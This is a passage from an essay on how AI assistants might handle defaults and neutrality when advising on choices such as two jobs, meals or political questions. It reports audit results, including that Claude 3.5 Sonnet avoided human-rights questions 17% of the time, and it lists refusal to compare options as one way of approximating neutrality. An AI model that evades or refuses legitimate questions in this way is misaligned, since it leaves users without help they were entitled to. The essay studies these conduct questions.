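Active choice makes the user set the weights herself. Hausman and Welch regard mandated choice as one of the few methods that help people without pushing them towards a particular option. Sunstein and Thaler object that many people would rather not choose, so forcing them to do it is itself paternalistic. Both points can be right. Active choice is more neutral between the jobs than the other methods, but it is less neutral between users, because it suits people who know what they want and have time to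 say so. Someone who finds the question hard may answer carelessly, or may close the window and get the default for people who never answer.

The wording of the question can also influence the answer. Sunstein and Thaler report a study of how much people would pay to reduce their risk of death or injury on the road. The researchers showed each person either £25 or £75, then moved the amount up or down to find the most she would definitely pay and the least she would definitely refuse to pay. For one reduction in the risk of death, people who started from £25 would pay at most £149, while those who started from £75 would definitely pay £232. The researchers knew that the starting amount could influence answers but had hoped that the effect would be small. A slider for pay that starts at 0.5 could pull answers towards the middle in the same way.

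Leaving the starting weights blank would remove that number but not the order of the goods or their names. "Family time" sounds more appealing than "hours not worked". People also get used to prompts. Ivanković and Moles describe a student who reads the cafeteria's posters about food choices for several days, then stops noticing them as his exams approach. Users would probably also stop noticing an assistant's questions about weights if it asked before every recommendation. If it asked once and remembered the answer, that answer would become a default.

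### Goods that are on a par

So far each method has assumed that every user has a correct weight on pay, whether or not the assistant knows it. Some philosophers doubt this because they think two options can be on a par, meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal.

Suppose a user can't say whether job A or job B is better for her, and still can't after A's employer raises its offer, lifting A's pay score from 9 to 9.5. The two jobs weren't exactly equal for her, because then any improvement to A would have made it the better job. Her indecision makes sense if she regards every weight on pay from 0.35 to 0.5 as reasonable. The higher offer lowers the weight at which A overtakes B from 3/7 to 0.4, which is still inside her range.

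A sceptic would reply that the person choosing between the jobs has an exact weight but doesn't know it. More thought or information should then reveal it, and an assistant could help by asking good questions. But if the jobs are on a par, she has no exact weight to discover, however much information she gets. People in this position can seldom tell which explanation is true of them.

Parity doesn't rule out all advice. The third job scores at least as high as A and B across the user's whole range of weights. At a weight of 0.35 it scores 7.3, against 6.95 for B and 6.4 for A. At 0.5 it scores 7, level with A and ahead of B. An assistant that used the range would recommend the third job, and would leave the choice between A and B to her if the third job were no longer available.

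If A and B are on a par, an assistant whose hidden default steers a user to A does not make her worse off, but Hausman and Welch's objection still applies because the assistant has made a decision that was hers to make. Sunstein and Thaler's advice to choose whatever benefits people most does not help in choosing the default here, since neither option benefits her more. Parity is also a problem for Goldin and Reck's method. Some people may follow defaults because the options are on a par for them, in which case they have no hidden preference to estimate.

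### Whether neutrality can come in degrees

Fisher and colleagues argue that political neutrality is impossible for related reasons. They say a moderate view is still a position, inaction helps whichever side is already stronger, and the idea of neutrality favours values such as tolerance. These points also apply to career advice, where equal weights are a position and an assistant that declines to compare two jobs leaves the user to the influence of the website and the recruiter.

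They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who thought neutrality could be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it. They rate each one on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency. The table applies their methods to the two jobs. The last column shows the qualities they think each method lacks in politics, though these may differ for jobs.

| Approximation | What an assistant might do with the two jobs | What it lacks |
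|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Decline to compare them | Usefulness, user agency |
| Avoidance | Give general facts about working hours | Clarity, user agency |
| Reasonable pluralism | Make the case for each job | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | Recommend A and state the weights behind the advice | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | Use the same weights for everyone | User agency |
| Reflective neutrality | Use the user's own apparent weights | Safety, fairness |
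| System transparency | Publish the assistant's general leanings | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | Let users pick between assistants that lean differently | Safety, clarity |

The claims that neutrality is impossible and that it can be approximated are compatible. No weighting leaves every choice as it would have been, but some practices depend less on one contested weight than others do. When a user is choosing between two jobs, the easiest improvement is for the assistant to state where its recommendation changes. It could tell her that job A comes out ahead if a point of pay is worth more to her than three quarters of a point of family time. This gives every user the comparison they need, whereas a plain recommendation of A suits only some of them. The assistant would still have to translate points into money and hours, and nobody has tested whether users would act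 on the comparison.

Some approximations of neutrality conflict, such as uniform and reflective neutrality, which require opposite treatment of users. Diversity between assistants helps only if the assistants differ and people know how, and the audits showed that assistants do not always differ.

Fisher and colleagues also tested how four models answered 3,000 prompts asking for opinions on political questions. They treated an answer covering all reasonable views as the ideal, and GPT-4o gave such an answer 99.3 percent of the time. Meta's Llama 3.3 took a side in 8.1 percent of its answers, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in about 21 percent. These figures are rough because GPT-4o itself classified the answers, and two people who checked 15 answers from each set of questions agreed 75 percent of the time.

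The researchers thought a direct answer was best on questions about universal human rights, but Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several sides 69 percent of the time and avoided the question 17 percent of the time. Presenting several sides is therefore not always better. A model that does so in political debates may also still always recommend the better-paid job.

### Declared perspectives and ethical defaults

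If an assistant can't avoid having a view, it could offer several and label them. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* describes a small web application that first gives a political answer meant to be neutral, then lets the user request another from a menu of ideological perspectives. The essay suggests three designs for a commercial chatbot: an invitation after the answer to see other perspectives, several perspectives side by side, and a choice of perspective before the conversation begins. A careers assistant could similarly offer to compare jobs for someone who puts income first and someone who puts family first.

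The author acknowledges that choosing a perspective is annoying, that few people might accept the invitation, and that a badly written perspective could be a caricature. A reader of the essay asked why the menu had no social democrat or Green option. A careers menu could likewise leave out people who mainly want interesting work. The neutral first answer is still a default for anyone who never opens the menu, so if few users change their settings, declared perspectives would protect only a minority.

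Under American government guidance quoted in the essay, developers should not build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user has asked for them or they are "readily accessible to the end user". If this standard were extended to personal advice, companies could keep any weights they disclosed. Disclosure would help users who read it, but it would not make the weights any more suitable for those who don't.

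Others would give up the search for neutral defaults and choose ethical ones openly. Some advocates of animal welfare want assistants to suggest plant-based meals to users who ask for a quick dinner without mentioning a diet, though users could still ask for meat. They also want assistants to give weight to the environment in travel advice. They argue that the usual suggestions already favour convenience and existing habits, so replacing them would substitute one set of values for another.

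The case for choosing a default is stronger for meals and flights than for jobs. Goldin says choosing a default is easier, even when people's preferences are unclear, if there are strong independent grounds for thinking one option is better for the chooser or if the choice has large effects on other people. Advocates of plant-based defaults cite effects on animals and the climate, and a diner's own preferences don't settle how much those effects matter. Choosing between pay and family time mainly affects the user and her household, and experts have no special knowledge of which she should value more.

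Critics object that a company would be promoting a contested moral view to millions of people at once. Advocates propose following the balance of opinion among ethicists, but somebody would still have to decide which ethicists count and what to do when they disagree. A government could use the same method to promote its own ideology. Heavy-handed defaults may also backfire. Carolyn, the expert cafeteria manager, expects meat-eating customers to resist if she puts the vegan dish in the most prominent place, so she puts it in the second most prominent. That may work better, but it works because fewer customers notice what she is doing, and Hausman and Welch object to that kind of influence. An assistant that explained why it had suggested chickpeas would avoid their objection but might annoy some users.
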